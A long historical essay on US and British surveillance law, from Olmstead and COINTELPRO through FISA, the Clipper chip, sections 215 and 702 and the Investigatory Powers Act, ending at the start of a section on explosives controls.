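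Justice Louis Brandeis began his dissent with the amendment's purpose. When the country adopted it, a government could learn a man's secrets only by forcing him to talk or breaking into his house, so its wording covered those methods. Brandeis saw no real difference between a sealed letter and a private call, but he considered wiretapping a worse intrusion than opening mail because it exposed everyone who called the suspect or received a call from him. He expected that governments would one day be able to reproduce a person's papers in court without taking them out of the drawer. The government had conceded that the wiretapping was unreasonable if it counted as a search, so the constitutional question was only whether it did.

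Oliver Wendell Holmes also dissented, writing that he would rather let some criminals escape than have the government "play an ignoble part". Harlan Fiske Stone, who had restricted the Bureau in 1924 and now sat on the Court, agreed with both men.

### A ban with a gap in it

Section 605 of the Communications Act of 1934 forbade anyone to intercept a message and divulge its contents without the sender's permission. In 1937 the Supreme Court held that the ban applied to federal agents, so prosecutors could not use what agents had heard on a wiretap. In 1939 it also barred evidence that agents had found by following up an illegal tap.

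Justice Department lawyers argued that, because the ban joined "intercept" and "divulge" with the word "and", an agent broke the law only if he did both. They did not count passing notes to a colleague in the government as divulging. This let the Bureau use wiretaps to gather information, though not to convict anyone.

Attorney General Robert Jackson stopped the wiretapping in March 1940. On 21 May, as German armies advanced through France, President Franklin Roosevelt overruled him in a confidential memorandum. Roosevelt accepted the Court's decision for ordinary cases but was sure the justices had never meant it to apply to national defence. He authorised Jackson to approve taps on people suspected of "subversive activities", including spying, and told him to use as few as possible and to limit them to foreigners where he could.

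That same year Jackson warned that "subversive", unlike "murder" or "larceny", had no definite meaning. The Church Committee later quoted him with approval. In 1946 Attorney General Tom Clark asked President Harry Truman to renew the wiretapping authority Roosevelt had granted. Truman signed Clark's letter, which left out Roosevelt's instruction to use few taps and to target foreigners where possible, and extended the authority to domestic security.

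The FBI used more than 6,000 wiretaps during the Second World War, according to *FBI Independence as a Threat to Civil Liberties* (Walker 2018). The Attorney General was supposed to approve each one in advance, but the Church Committee found that he sometimes did so only afterwards. The committee also reported that agents opened mail and broke into buildings without seeking permission from anyone outside the Bureau.

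### Katz and the wiretap law of 1968

In 1965 FBI agents attached a microphone to the outside of a public telephone booth in Los Angeles, where Charles Katz was placing illegal bets. This was lawful under Taft's reasoning because nothing had entered the booth. In December 1967 the Supreme Court abandoned that reasoning and ruled for Katz by seven votes to one. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places". Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote the test that courts later adopted, under which the person must expect privacy and society must accept that expectation as reasonable. The Bill of Rights Institute's *Olmstead v. United States* names Brandeis's dissent as a primary influence on the Katz decision.

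Stewart also wrote that a judge could properly have authorised the recording, because the agents had switched on the microphone only while Katz was in the booth and had recorded only his side of the conversation. But they had set these limits themselves, without asking a judge.

Congress wrote the procedure for wiretaps into law in June 1968. To get an order, investigators had to show a judge probable cause that a particular person was committing a crime listed in the law, and that the tapped calls would concern that crime. They also had to show that ordinary methods had failed, would probably fail or were too dangerous. An order lasted up to 30 days, and a judge could renew it. Agents had to avoid recording irrelevant calls, and the court had to notify the people named in the order afterwards, normally within 90 days. A court could exclude evidence from an unlawful tap, and officials had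 to publish figures on wiretaps every year.

These rules were much stricter than those Jackson or Clark had followed, but they also made wiretapping an ordinary part of police work, because a detective who met them could play the recording to a jury. Judges approved about 170 orders in 1968, all for state investigators, and more than 800 in 1971. According to American Heritage, the FBI had learned a good deal about the Mafia from its earlier microphones but could not use that information in court. Between 1981 and 1983 the Bureau gathered evidence that led to 2,500 convictions for organised crime. A 1970 racketeering law also helped, because it let prosecutors charge a whole criminal enterprise at once.

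The Act of 1968 left a large gap, because one clause said that nothing in it limited the president's constitutional power to protect national security. The government relied on that power when it tapped calls without a warrant in a case against members of the White Panther Party, a radical group in Michigan. It accused one of them of bombing a CIA office. In June 1972 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the clause gave the president no power and that surveillance of domestic groups required a warrant. Boise State University's *Curtailment of the National Security State* (2019) says warrantless searches "were supposed to come to a halt" then. They continued, partly because the Court had not ruled on foreign powers and their agents, and another agency was collecting Americans' telegrams as foreign intelligence.

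### Project SHAMROCK

During the Second World War, American censors had access to every international telegram. In August 1945 the Army sent two men to New York to ask the telegraph companies for permission to keep copying foreign governments' messages in peacetime. The Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* reconstructs the negotiations from the Army's letters. An official at ITT flatly refused. After Western Union agreed, the men went back to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company that failed to cooperate. ITT gave way that day, and RCA soon joined.

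The companies' lawyers advised against it because section 605 covered telegrams too, so the companies wanted the government to promise to protect them from prosecution. James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, gave that assurance in 1947 but warned that he could not bind his successors. The next year his office asked Congress to change section 605. A Senate committee approved the amendment in private, though not unanimously, and the administration dropped it to avoid an open debate. The companies last asked for assurances in 1949, and the project continued until 1975.

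The National Security Agency (NSA), which Truman created in 1952 to intercept foreign communications, inherited SHAMROCK. RCA and ITT handed over nearly all their international traffic, while Western Union supplied only certain foreign messages. This was bulk collection, which means gathering records on everyone who uses a service, without individual suspicion. At first staff sorted paper tapes by hand, and probably had too many to select messages by content. In the early 1960s RCA switched to magnetic tape, and by 1964 the NSA could search RCA's telegrams electronically for chosen names.

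Other agencies supplied those names on "watch lists". From 1967 the lists included people and groups active in the civil rights and anti-war movements, because officials wanted to know whether foreigners were influencing them. In SHAMROCK's last two or three years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month. The companies never asked whether the NSA was reading their American customers' messages.

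Limits on wiretapping could even increase this kind of surveillance. In 1970 federal drug agents wanted to listen to calls to South America from public telephones in New York. They decided they could not legally tap the telephones, so they asked the NSA to monitor the international circuits, which carried calls from cities all over the United States.

### COINTELPRO

Stone's ban on political investigations lasted twelve years. In August 1936 Roosevelt asked Hoover to assess the threat from communists and fascists. Hoover proposed using the budget clause of 1916, which Stone had left in place. According to American Heritage, the Secretary of State gave the order but never put it in writing. In 1939 Hoover re-established the General Intelligence Division, whose files he had kept.

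A 1940 law made it a crime to advocate the violent overthrow of the government, and prosecutors used it to convict the leaders of the Communist Party. In the mid-1950s the Supreme Court narrowed the law so far that such prosecutions became almost impossible. The FBI responded by secretly disrupting the party. The Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976), titled with the FBI's abbreviation for "counterintelligence program", describes five such programmes.

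| Programme | Dates | Some of the targets |
|---|---|---|
| Communist Party USA | 1956–71 | Party members, and civil rights leaders whom the Bureau considered insufficiently anti-communist |
| Socialist Workers Party | 1961–69 | Party members, and outsiders who sponsored anti-war demonstrations with them |
| White Hate Groups | 1964–71 | The Ku Klux Klan |
| Black Nationalist-Hate Groups | 1967–71 | The Black Panthers, most black student groups, and Martin Luther King's nonviolent Southern Christian Leadership Conference |
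| New Left | 1968–71 | Students for a Democratic Society, underground newspapers and the whole of Antioch College |

FBI headquarters approved 2,370 actions. Agents posted anonymous letters accusing activists of adultery, tried to get teachers dismissed, and spread false rumours that members of violent groups were informers. A senior official testified that nobody had died from being falsely called an informer. When asked whether that was luck or planning, he said it "just happened that way". Agents also wrote to the leader of a Chicago street gang that the Panthers had "a hit out" for him, hoping he would retaliate. According to the Bureau's own records, the actions led to at least four assaults.

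From late 1963 the FBI set out to destroy Martin Luther King Jr.'s reputation. It hid microphones in his hotel rooms and mailed him a recording with a note. King and his advisers read the note as a threat to release the recording unless he killed himself.

Every Bureau witness told the Committee that he had been trying to prevent violence. Some of the targets were violent. The Klan was murdering civil rights workers, and a paid informer in its ranks helped to convict the killers of one of them. The informer had himself beaten black people with chains and blackjacks while working for the Bureau. But the Bureau also acted against students who carried signs with rude words on them and had no connection with violence. Tom Charles Huston, a White House aide who had drawn up a plan for more illegal surveillance in 1970, later said the risk was that officials would move "from the kid with a bomb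 to the kid with a picket sign".

The wider surveillance produced little. The Church Committee cites a study by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, of 17,528 FBI intelligence investigations of individuals in 1974. Only 1.3 per cent led to a prosecution and conviction, and in about 2 per cent the Bureau learned in advance of some activity, legal or criminal. These figures would not include any plot that collapsed because its members feared informers, and the Committee accepted that infiltrating terrorist groups had prevented serious violence. It did not say the same of the rest of the half a million investigations of "subversives" that the FBI conducted between 1960 and 1974. Prosecutors had charged no one since 1957 under the laws against overthrowing the government, which supposedly justified these investigations.

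### From a burglary to the Church Committee

On the night of 8 March 1971, eight opponents of the Vietnam War broke into the FBI's small office in Media, Pennsylvania. They took more than 1,000 documents and posted copies to newspapers and members of Congress. According to HeinOnline (2026), the vast majority were reports on mostly nonviolent left-wing and anti-war groups, and only two were about white nationalists. But the burglars themselves classed about 40 per cent of the papers as political surveillance. Many of the others were manuals, routine forms and files on ordinary crimes.

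One sheet stolen from the FBI carried the unexplained word "COINTELPRO". Hoover ended the COINTELPRO programmes in April 1971. Carl Stern, a television reporter, sued for the records and won the release of some of them in 1973. The FBI never caught the burglars, most of whom identified themselves in 2014.

Hoover died in 1972. The Watergate scandal forced President Richard Nixon to resign in August 1974, and that December the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had spied on Americans at home. In January 1975 the Senate set up a committee under Frank Church of Idaho. Its counsel L. Britt Snider recalls in *Unlucky SHAMROCK* that he had worked on an earlier Senate inquiry into Army surveillance.

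The NSA did not confirm SHAMROCK's existence when the Committee first asked, and it objected to publication. Church read the findings into the public record anyway on 6 November 1975. The Church Committee (1975) reported that the companies had decided from the outset to keep no documents. The Secretary of Defense had already shut the project down on 15 May. The NSA said that SHAMROCK was no longer a valuable source and that the risk of exposure had grown.

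The Committee's final report of 1976 gave the scale of the other programmes:

- FBI headquarters held more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files and had opened 65,000 of them in 1972 alone.
- The CIA had opened and photographed nearly 250,000 letters between 1953 and 1973, and built a computer index of about 1.5 million names from them.
- The Army had kept files on an estimated 100,000 Americans.
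- The FBI had investigated the NAACP, the main civil rights organisation, for over 25 years, although a report in the first year had found that it tended to avoid communists.

### The Levi guidelines and the Act of 1978

Attorney General Edward Levi issued new rules for the FBI in March 1976. To open a full domestic security investigation, agents now needed specific facts suggesting that a person or group was, or might be, using force or violence in breach of federal law. The number of open investigations fell from more than 21,000 in mid-1973 to a few hundred by the end of 1976. Most of the fall came before Levi's rules, as the Bureau closed cases under public scrutiny.

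The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 dealt with the gap the Supreme Court had left six years earlier. It created a secret court of seven federal judges, selected by the Chief Justice, to hear applications for wiretaps on foreign powers and their agents inside the United States. The government had to show probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent, but did not have to show that a crime had taken place. It could not treat an American as a foreign agent solely for speech or other activities that the First Amendment protects. The Act also repealed the 1968 clause on the president's powers and made it a crime for officials to wiretap without legal authority.

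Like the law of 1968, the Act gave a disputed practice a secure legal basis. The secret court approved about 200 applications in 1979, its first full year, and refused none. Targets had no lawyer in the court and usually never learned of the surveillance unless the government prosecuted them. The Act did not cover most of the NSA's interception of international radio and satellite traffic, as long as the agency did not target a particular American in the country. The Church Committee had already warned that more and more calls and telegrams were travelling through the air.

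### Why some limits held

The rule against using illegally obtained evidence worked well when officials wanted a conviction. It had almost no effect on SHAMROCK or COINTELPRO, since neither was meant to produce evidence for a trial. When a prosecution involved secret intelligence work, the rule could expose it. In 1973, questions about surveillance in criminal cases led the Justice Department to the NSA's watch lists, which the head of its criminal division had never heard of. In one case, the government dropped the charges.

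The FBI could easily evade orders from a single official. In 1943 Attorney General Francis Biddle told Hoover to abolish an index of people the Bureau planned to detain in an emergency. Hoover renamed it instead, and it later grew to at least 26,000 names.

Walker blames the Bureau's independence from presidents and attorneys general for such abuses and wants firmer political control. Some of the Church Committee's evidence supports him, including a former Attorney General's admission that he could not have stopped the Bureau. But presidents from Roosevelt to Nixon accepted or asked for political intelligence, so firmer control might have led the Bureau to gather more of it. Roosevelt had the Bureau file the names of people who sent telegrams opposing his defence policy, and Lyndon Johnson had it check his election opponent's staff.

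Congress and the Justice Department went on restricting surveillance while the bombings continued. In January 1975, three days before the Senate created the Committee, Puerto Rican nationalists killed four people at Fraunces Tavern in New York. That December, a bomb at the city's LaGuardia airport killed eleven. The reforms went ahead because the burglars, reporters and Senate investigators had obtained the agencies' papers, which implicated presidents of both parties. Watergate had also made it hard for officials to ask for trust.

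Congress never passed a law setting out what the FBI could investigate, so Levi's guidelines remained an Attorney General's policy, like Stone's, and another Attorney General loosened them in 1983. The 1978 Act was harder to undo, because a president who wanted wider powers had to ask Congress to amend it or break the law.

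## Encryption, the internet and the response to September 11

By the early 1990s the FBI had clear legal procedures for wiretapping, but it feared that changes in the telephone network would make many wiretaps impossible. Agents with a court order had usually clipped their equipment to the copper wires that ran from the suspect's house to the exchange. Digital networks no longer tied each person to a particular wire. A fibre-optic cable carried thousands of calls mixed together, a mobile phone had no wire, and a call that the exchange forwarded elsewhere never reached the suspect's line. In 1994 the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, told Congress that a survey had found 183 cases in which new technology had hindered investigators.

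### Networks built for wiretapping

Congress responded that October with the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA). Telephone companies already had to help with wiretaps on their existing networks, but the act required them to design their networks so that wiretaps would work. A company had to be able to isolate one customer's calls and the numbers he dialled, and send them to investigators elsewhere. It had to do this without the customer noticing and without sending investigators anyone else's calls. Congress authorised $500 million to alter old equipment.

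CALEA preserved the practical ability of the police to listen to calls but gave them no new right to do so, and they still needed a court order. Congress barred officials from dictating a network's design, exempted internet services, and required a company to unscramble a call only if it had supplied the encryption and held the key. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission narrowed the internet exemption by applying the Act to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary telephone network, and an appeals court upheld the decision.

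Engineers warned that intruders could use the same built-in access. In November 2024 the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency confirmed that hackers linked to China had broken into several telecommunications companies and copied some of the information those companies had gathered for the police under court orders.

### The Clipper chip

A wiretap is of little use if callers scramble their words. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program that even governments were thought unable to break. AT&T was preparing to sell a device that scrambled telephone calls. In April 1993 President Bill Clinton's administration proposed a substitute called the Clipper chip, which would encrypt calls strongly but let the government keep a key to decrypt them.

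Each chip had a serial number and its own permanent key. The government would split a copy of that key into two parts and give one to each of two federal agencies, neither of which could use its part alone. When a call began, the two telephones agreed on a temporary key to scramble it. The chip then sent its serial number and a copy of the temporary key encrypted with the permanent key. Police with a wiretap order would read the serial number, collect both parts of the permanent key, decrypt the temporary key and listen to the call.

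In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way round this. The receiving chip checked that the block was genuine using a code with only 65,536 possible values. Blaze could generate fake blocks until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average. The call would then be encrypted as usual, but the police could not use the fake block to decrypt it.

The flaw embarrassed the government, but Clipper failed mainly because hardly anyone wanted it. The NSA had designed the cipher and kept it secret, so outsiders could not properly check it. Foreign customers had no reason to buy a telephone if the US government held the keys, and criminals could use PGP instead. In a 1994 Time/CNN poll, 80 per cent of Americans opposed the chip after pollsters explained it. The administration had abandoned Clipper by 1996, and in 2000 it relaxed the export controls that had kept American companies from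 selling strong encryption abroad.

With Clipper, the government sought surveillance power and failed to get it. Clipper was voluntary, so it depended on millions of people choosing to buy it. By contrast, Harcourt had needed only Parliament's votes for his explosives bill, and CALEA bound a few companies that the government already regulated.

The harm the FBI predicted was slow to arrive. The courts' annual wiretap reports recorded no case before 2012 in which encryption had kept investigators from understanding what they intercepted, and only four that year. These figures leave out wiretaps that investigators never attempted because they expected encryption. Meanwhile, the NSA was looking for other ways to read encrypted communications. Documents published in 2013 described a programme, costing about $250 million a year, that included secretly weakening commercial encryption products.

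### The USA PATRIOT Act

On 11 September 2001, nineteen al-Qaeda hijackers seized four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act 45 days later, while anthrax sent through the post was disrupting Congress. The Senate had passed it by 98 votes to 1. These were among its main changes to surveillance:

| Section | Before | From October 2001 |
|---|---|---|
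| 206 | An intelligence wiretap order applied to a named company | An order could follow a suspect who kept changing telephones |
| 213 | No statute set general rules for searching a home and telling the owner later | Agents could delay telling the owner, whatever the federal crime |
| 215 | The FBI could obtain records about a suspected foreign agent from four kinds of business, such as hotels and car-hire firms | The FBI could obtain "any tangible things" for an investigation of terrorism or spying |
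| 218 | Foreign intelligence had to be "the purpose" of a wiretap under the 1978 surveillance Act | It had to be only "a significant purpose", so agents could also be preparing a prosecution |
| 505 | To demand records by national security letter, which needs no judge, the FBI had to have specific facts linking them to a foreign agent | The records had only to be relevant to a terrorism or spying investigation |

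Section 213 is the clearest case of function creep. In the year to September 2013, investigators made 11,129 requests under it, mostly in drug cases, and only 51 concerned terrorism. Congress had written the section to cover any federal crime, so the text allowed these uses, but its supporters had presented it to the public as a measure against terrorism.

The FBI made about 8,500 requests by national security letter in 2000 and more than 56,000 in 2004. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2026), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, counts between 29,000 and 38,000 requests a year from 2023 to 2025. That is well below the peak but more than three times the level before the attacks, which fits the ratchet closely.

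Congress set sixteen provisions, including sections 206, 215 and 218, to expire on 31 December 2005. In March 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent and gave sections 206 and 215 a new expiry date.

### Section 215 and the call records

Librarians led the early opposition to section 215. The "tangible things" it covered included books and papers, and librarians feared that the FBI would ask who had borrowed what, but they could not know about the section's most important use.

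In October 2001 Bush secretly authorised the NSA to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk without a court order. The records, a kind of metadata, listed the numbers on each call, its time and its length, but not what anyone said. In May 2006 the government moved this programme under section 215 by asking the secret court created in 1978 to order telephone companies to hand over the records. Congress had just amended the section to require reasonable grounds to believe that the things sought were "relevant to an authorized investigation".

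Nearly all the records concerned people whom nobody suspected of anything. The government argued that the whole collection was relevant because analysts could not find unknown terrorists' calls without it. The court agreed, but until 2013 it wrote no opinion explaining how the statute allowed this.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal agency with five members, rejected this reading by three votes to two. PCLOB's *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014) gives four main reasons:

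- the records had no connection to any particular FBI investigation when the government collected them
- if every call in the country is relevant, the word no longer limits anything
- the orders made companies supply new records every day, although the section covered only records that already existed
- the section let the FBI obtain records, and these went to the NSA.

The government also argued that Congress had approved the court's interpretation by renewing the section in 2010 and 2011. The Board replied that accepting this argument would undermine the public's ability to know what the law is (reprinted in Techdirt, 2014). The Board had the better argument, since voters could hardly have objected to an interpretation they were not allowed to read.

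### How one number led to thousands

The NSA could lawfully search the call records only by starting from a "seed", usually a telephone number that officials had reasonable grounds to associate with a terrorist group. Analysts then used contact chaining, which collects the numbers that called the seed or were called by it, then the numbers linked to those in the same way, and so on. Each step is called a "hop", and the rules allowed three hops until 2014.

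PCLOB works through an example in which every number has 75 new contacts:

- The first hop reaches 75 numbers.
- The second reaches 75 × 75 = 5,625.
- The third reaches 75 × 75 × 75 = 421,875.

One seed therefore leads to 427,575 numbers. The NSA used about 300 seeds in 2012, which on the same assumption would lead to 128 million numbers. The true figure would have been lower because people share contacts. The results went into a separate database, where analysts could search them without meeting the suspicion test again. In January 2014 President Barack Obama cut the limit to two hops, which reduces the total for one seed to 5,700.

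The NSA did not always follow the suspicion rule. In 2009 the government admitted to the court that the agency had been checking each day's new records against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 had met the rule's standard. For several months afterwards, the NSA needed the court's approval for most searches.

### Snowden and section 702

In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any kind of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir", and then, "Not wittingly". On 5 June *The Guardian* published a court order requiring a Verizon company to hand over all its customers' call records daily. The source was Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor who had copied many secret documents.

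The next day's stories were about section 702, under which the NSA obtained emails and other messages from companies such as Google and Microsoft. This collection also began in October 2001 as a secret programme without court orders. The *New York Times* revealed part of it in 2005, and in 2008 Congress gave it a legal basis by adding section 702 to the 1978 Act.

Under section 702 the secret court approves rules and categories of intelligence once a year, and the agencies choose the targets themselves. For an ordinary wiretap under the 1978 Act, the court approves each target. A section 702 target must be a foreigner whom the agencies reasonably believe to be abroad, but need not be suspected of any crime. ODNI estimates that there were 349,823 such targets in 2025, compared with 606 under individual orders, which require probable cause. The first official count of section 702 targets, for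 2013, was 89,138.

An analyst has to select each email address or telephone number, so this is not bulk collection. It still gathers many Americans' messages, because foreigners write to Americans, and the agencies may then search the stored messages for an American by name. Critics say this lets the FBI avoid the warrant it would need to read the same person's email directly. The government replies that it has already collected the messages lawfully, so looking through them is not a new search.

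The FBI has repeatedly broken its own rules for these searches. A court opinion released in 2023 described improper searches for information about people arrested at protests after the police killing of George Floyd, suspects in the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

Searches have since become much rarer. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet, reports that the FBI used 119,383 search terms for Americans in 2022, 57,094 in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. It puts compliance with the rules at 98.9 per cent.

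These counts can be too high or too low. ODNI explains that if one search in a batch of fifty concerns an American, the FBI counts all fifty. But Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* describes press reports of an unpublished ruling that criticised agencies for using filters to pick out Americans' messages without recording this as a search. If those reports are right, some of the decline may be due to officials using filters that weren't counted as searches.

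### What the programmes found

Two weeks after the first Snowden story, Obama said that the programmes had averted at least 50 threats. Officials later gave Congress a list of 54 cases to which section 215 or section 702 had contributed. They linked about a dozen of these to the call records.

PCLOB studied those cases using classified files and briefings. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the call records made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation, and none in which they directly helped uncover an unknown plot or stop an attack. The records mostly duplicated what the FBI already knew, or reassured it that a foreign plotter had no contacts in the country. In seven years they had arguably helped identify one unknown suspect.

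That suspect was Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver convicted of sending about $8,500 to al-Shabaab, a Somali militant group. He was not planning an attack, and the Board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. In 2020 an appeals court upheld his conviction but ruled that the collection of call records had been illegal. The judges had seen the classified file and said it contradicted any impression officials had given that the programme was important to the case.

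Bergen, Sterman and colleagues (2014), at the think tank New America, used public evidence instead in *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?* They examined court records and news reports on 225 people charged with terrorism in the United States since September 2001 to find out what had started each investigation. The call records had an identifiable role in starting at most 1.8 per cent of the cases, or four people. Section 702 had a role in 4.4 per cent, or ten. Informants, tips from families and communities, and other ordinary methods started most of the rest.

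Wittes (2014), in *A Critique of the New America Foundation’s Recent NSA Report*, called this study "fatally flawed", and the study's method does have serious limits. In 62 of the 225 cases, the public record did not show how the investigation began, and such a record would tend to omit secret surveillance. A study of American prosecutions also misses plots that section 702 helped to stop abroad. These limits do much less to weaken the case against section 215, because PCLOB reached a similar conclusion using the secret files.

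The agencies' best argument for collecting call records in bulk concerned Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the September 11 hijackers. In 2000 he telephoned an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego. The NSA was monitoring the house's calls but did not realise that he was in the United States, and officials said they could have learned this from a national database of call records. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) answered that the government could have obtained the records of calls to that one number without collecting everyone else's. The CIA also knew that al-Mihdhar had an American visa but did not tell the FBI in time.

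Rachel Brand, one of the Board's two dissenters, objected to judging a preventive programme by whether it had already stopped an attack, since its value might become clear only in a future emergency. Her objection is fair when a programme has run for only a year or two, but after seven years its supporters should have had better evidence than the Moalin case.

The Board's report on section 702, in July 2014, was much more favourable. It reviewed about fifty terrorism cases, again with access to secret material. In about thirty, information from section 702 had first revealed an unknown terrorist or plot, and the fifty cases had led to well over a hundred arrests. Most of the plots were entirely abroad. The best-known American case was Najibullah Zazi's plan to bomb the New York subway in 2009. The NSA was watching an al-Qaeda email address in Pakistan when Zazi wrote to it for advice on making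 explosives. The Board found the core of the programme lawful and valuable, but thought that searching the collected data for Americans' communications brought it close to unreasonable under the Constitution.

In this comparison, surveillance that started from a suspect worked better than bulk collection. The NSA noticed Zazi's message because it was already watching the address he wrote to, whereas the call records covered the whole country and produced hardly anything new.

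More recent claims for section 702 are harder to assess. The government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it, and that it accounts for 95 per cent of the FBI's technical reporting on cyber threats. These figures show that analysts depend on the material, but not how often it changed a decision or whether analysts would have lost much of it if they had needed a warrant for searches about Americans.

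### The end of the call-records programme

An appeals court ruled in May 2015 that section 215 did not authorise bulk collection. The section expired at the end of that month, and on 2 June Congress revived it in the USA FREEDOM Act. The companies now kept the records, and the NSA could obtain them only with a court order naming a specific number or account. It could still follow two hops from a target, and orders on 40 targets in 2017 produced more than 534 million records, including duplicates.

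The narrower programme worked no better. In 2018 the NSA deleted three years of records after finding that companies had sent it some records it had no right to receive, and in 2019 it stopped using the system. In a later report on the Act, PCLOB found that the programme had cost about $100 million over four years and produced fifteen intelligence reports. Two contained information that was new to the FBI, and one of these led to a new investigation.

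Section 215 expired in March 2020, when the House, the Senate and President Donald Trump could not agree on a renewal. For new investigations, the law reverted to its older version, which covers only four kinds of business. Under an exception, the 2001 version still applies to investigations that began before the expiry and to offences that began or occurred before it. ODNI reports three orders under that exception in 2025, covering 268,369 telephone numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers.

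### A law that expired while collection continued

Section 702 has lasted longer. Congress renewed it for two years in April 2024, after an amendment requiring a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications failed in the House on a 212–212 tie. The renewal tightened the FBI's rules and banned most searches made only to find evidence of a crime. It also required more kinds of companies to cooperate and added international drug trafficking to the definition of foreign intelligence.

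Congress could not agree on another long renewal of Section 702 in 2026 and kept it in force with short extensions. The House passed a three-year renewal without a warrant requirement in late April, but the Senate voted 52 to 47 on 5 June against taking it up, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, attributes the collapse of Democratic support to Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a loyalist housing official, as temporary head of the intelligence agencies.

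Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the 2008 law keeps existing court authorisations in force until their own expiry dates. The court approved the latest ones on 17 March 2026, according to the Brennan Center, an advocacy group that wants a warrant requirement, so they last until March 2027. KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026), an NPR report, says that a company that refuses to comply risks a fine of $250,000 a day. In November the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, though he wanted the law renewed before companies began to resist.

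By early December Congress had still not renewed Section 702. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) describes an effort to add renewal to the annual defence bill. More than two dozen civil-liberties groups objected that this would avoid a separate vote on warrants. In their letter, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*, they also asked Congress to stop agencies buying Americans' data from commercial brokers. They argued that AI had made such data cheaper to analyse.

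If Congress does nothing, the agencies will generally need an individual order for each target whose messages they collect inside the United States. Even that is uncertain, because, according to the Congressional Research Service, two senior Republican senators asked the administration in June to draft an executive order, if necessary, authorising surveillance to fill the gap. The sunset clause has given critics bargaining power that Lord Salisbury was denied in 1883, but so far it has not stopped the surveillance.

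### Britain's Investigatory Powers Act

British agencies had also been secretly collecting telephone records in bulk, under a vaguely worded section of a 1984 telecommunications law. Ministers admitted this only in November 2015. Parliament then passed the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which explicitly allows bulk interception and bulk collection of communications records. It also lets ministers order internet companies to keep, for up to a year, records of the services their customers connect to. A judge must approve the minister's warrant for the most intrusive powers.

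Before the vote, David Anderson, the independent reviewer of terrorism laws, used his access to secret material to examine about sixty cases. He found that bulk telephone records had helped to disrupt terrorist operations, the opposite of PCLOB's conclusion about section 215. Both may be right, because the two reviews covered different databases and the British agencies could use theirs for more purposes.

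The Act has no sunset clause, and Parliament extended some of its powers in 2024. It also lets ministers order companies to keep the ability to remove encryption they have applied. In February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest encryption for cloud storage from British customers, after newspapers reported that the government had secretly ordered the company to provide access.

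## Controls on explosives, nuclear secrets, pathogens and air travel

The NSA collected records of nearly everyone's calls to look for a few terrorists. A government can instead use access-point controls, which apply where an attacker would have to buy or store something dangerous or enter a vulnerable place. Examples are licences for dynamite stores and metal detectors at departure gates. People who don't handle dynamite or fly don't encounter these two controls.

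### Licences for explosives

Britain already controlled explosives under the Explosives Act 1875 when Parliament made suspicious possession of them a crime in 1883. Parliament had passed the 1875 Act in response to accidents rather than attacks. In October 1874, a barge carrying gunpowder blew up on the Regent's Canal in London, killing its crew and damaging nearby houses.

The *Explosives Act, 1875*, as published in the Irish Statute Book, banned making gunpowder outside a licensed or already existing factory, with a fine of up to £100 a day. To open a new factory, an applicant had to send the government a scale plan showing the buildings, how much powder each would hold and how many people could work there. The local authority then heard objections. The Act set similar rules for storage and extended the system, with changes, to dynamite. A private person could still keep up to 30 pounds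 of gunpowder, and anyone could make a small amount for a chemical experiment. Chez Copeland claimed this kind of purpose in 2018.

The Act did little to stop the Fenians, who smuggled in dynamite or, like Alfred Whitehead, made their own explosive from ingredients that anyone could buy. Britain did not check most buyers of explosives until regulations of 1991 required them to get a certificate from the police.

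Congress first required federal licences for explosives in October 1917, six months after the United States entered the First World War. The Bureau of Mines issued them to people who made, sold, bought or used explosives or their ingredients. The law applied only in wartime, the kind of limit Lord Salisbury had wanted in 1883. The controls therefore lapsed after the war, and Congress had to revive them in December 1941.

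In October 1970, after a wave of bombings by political radicals and others, Congress permanently required manufacturers, importers and dealers of explosives to hold federal licences. Dealers had to record their sales and could not sell to people under 21, fugitives or anyone convicted of a serious crime. But customers who bought explosives in their home state needed no permit. They filled in a form, and nobody had to check their answers. In 2002 Congress began requiring a permit and a background check for every buyer.

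In 1975 Congress loosened one part of the law, raising the exemption for black powder used in antique guns from five pounds to 50. Hobby shooters were numerous and organised, and the bombers of 1970 were no longer in the news.

The worst attack of the period, the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995, largely bypassed the licensing system. Timothy McVeigh killed 168 people with a truck bomb made mostly from farm fertiliser, which his accomplice had bought under a false name. In 2007 Congress ordered the Department of Homeland Security to register buyers and sellers of that type of fertiliser, but more than a decade later the department had still not done so.

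### The dispute over tracers

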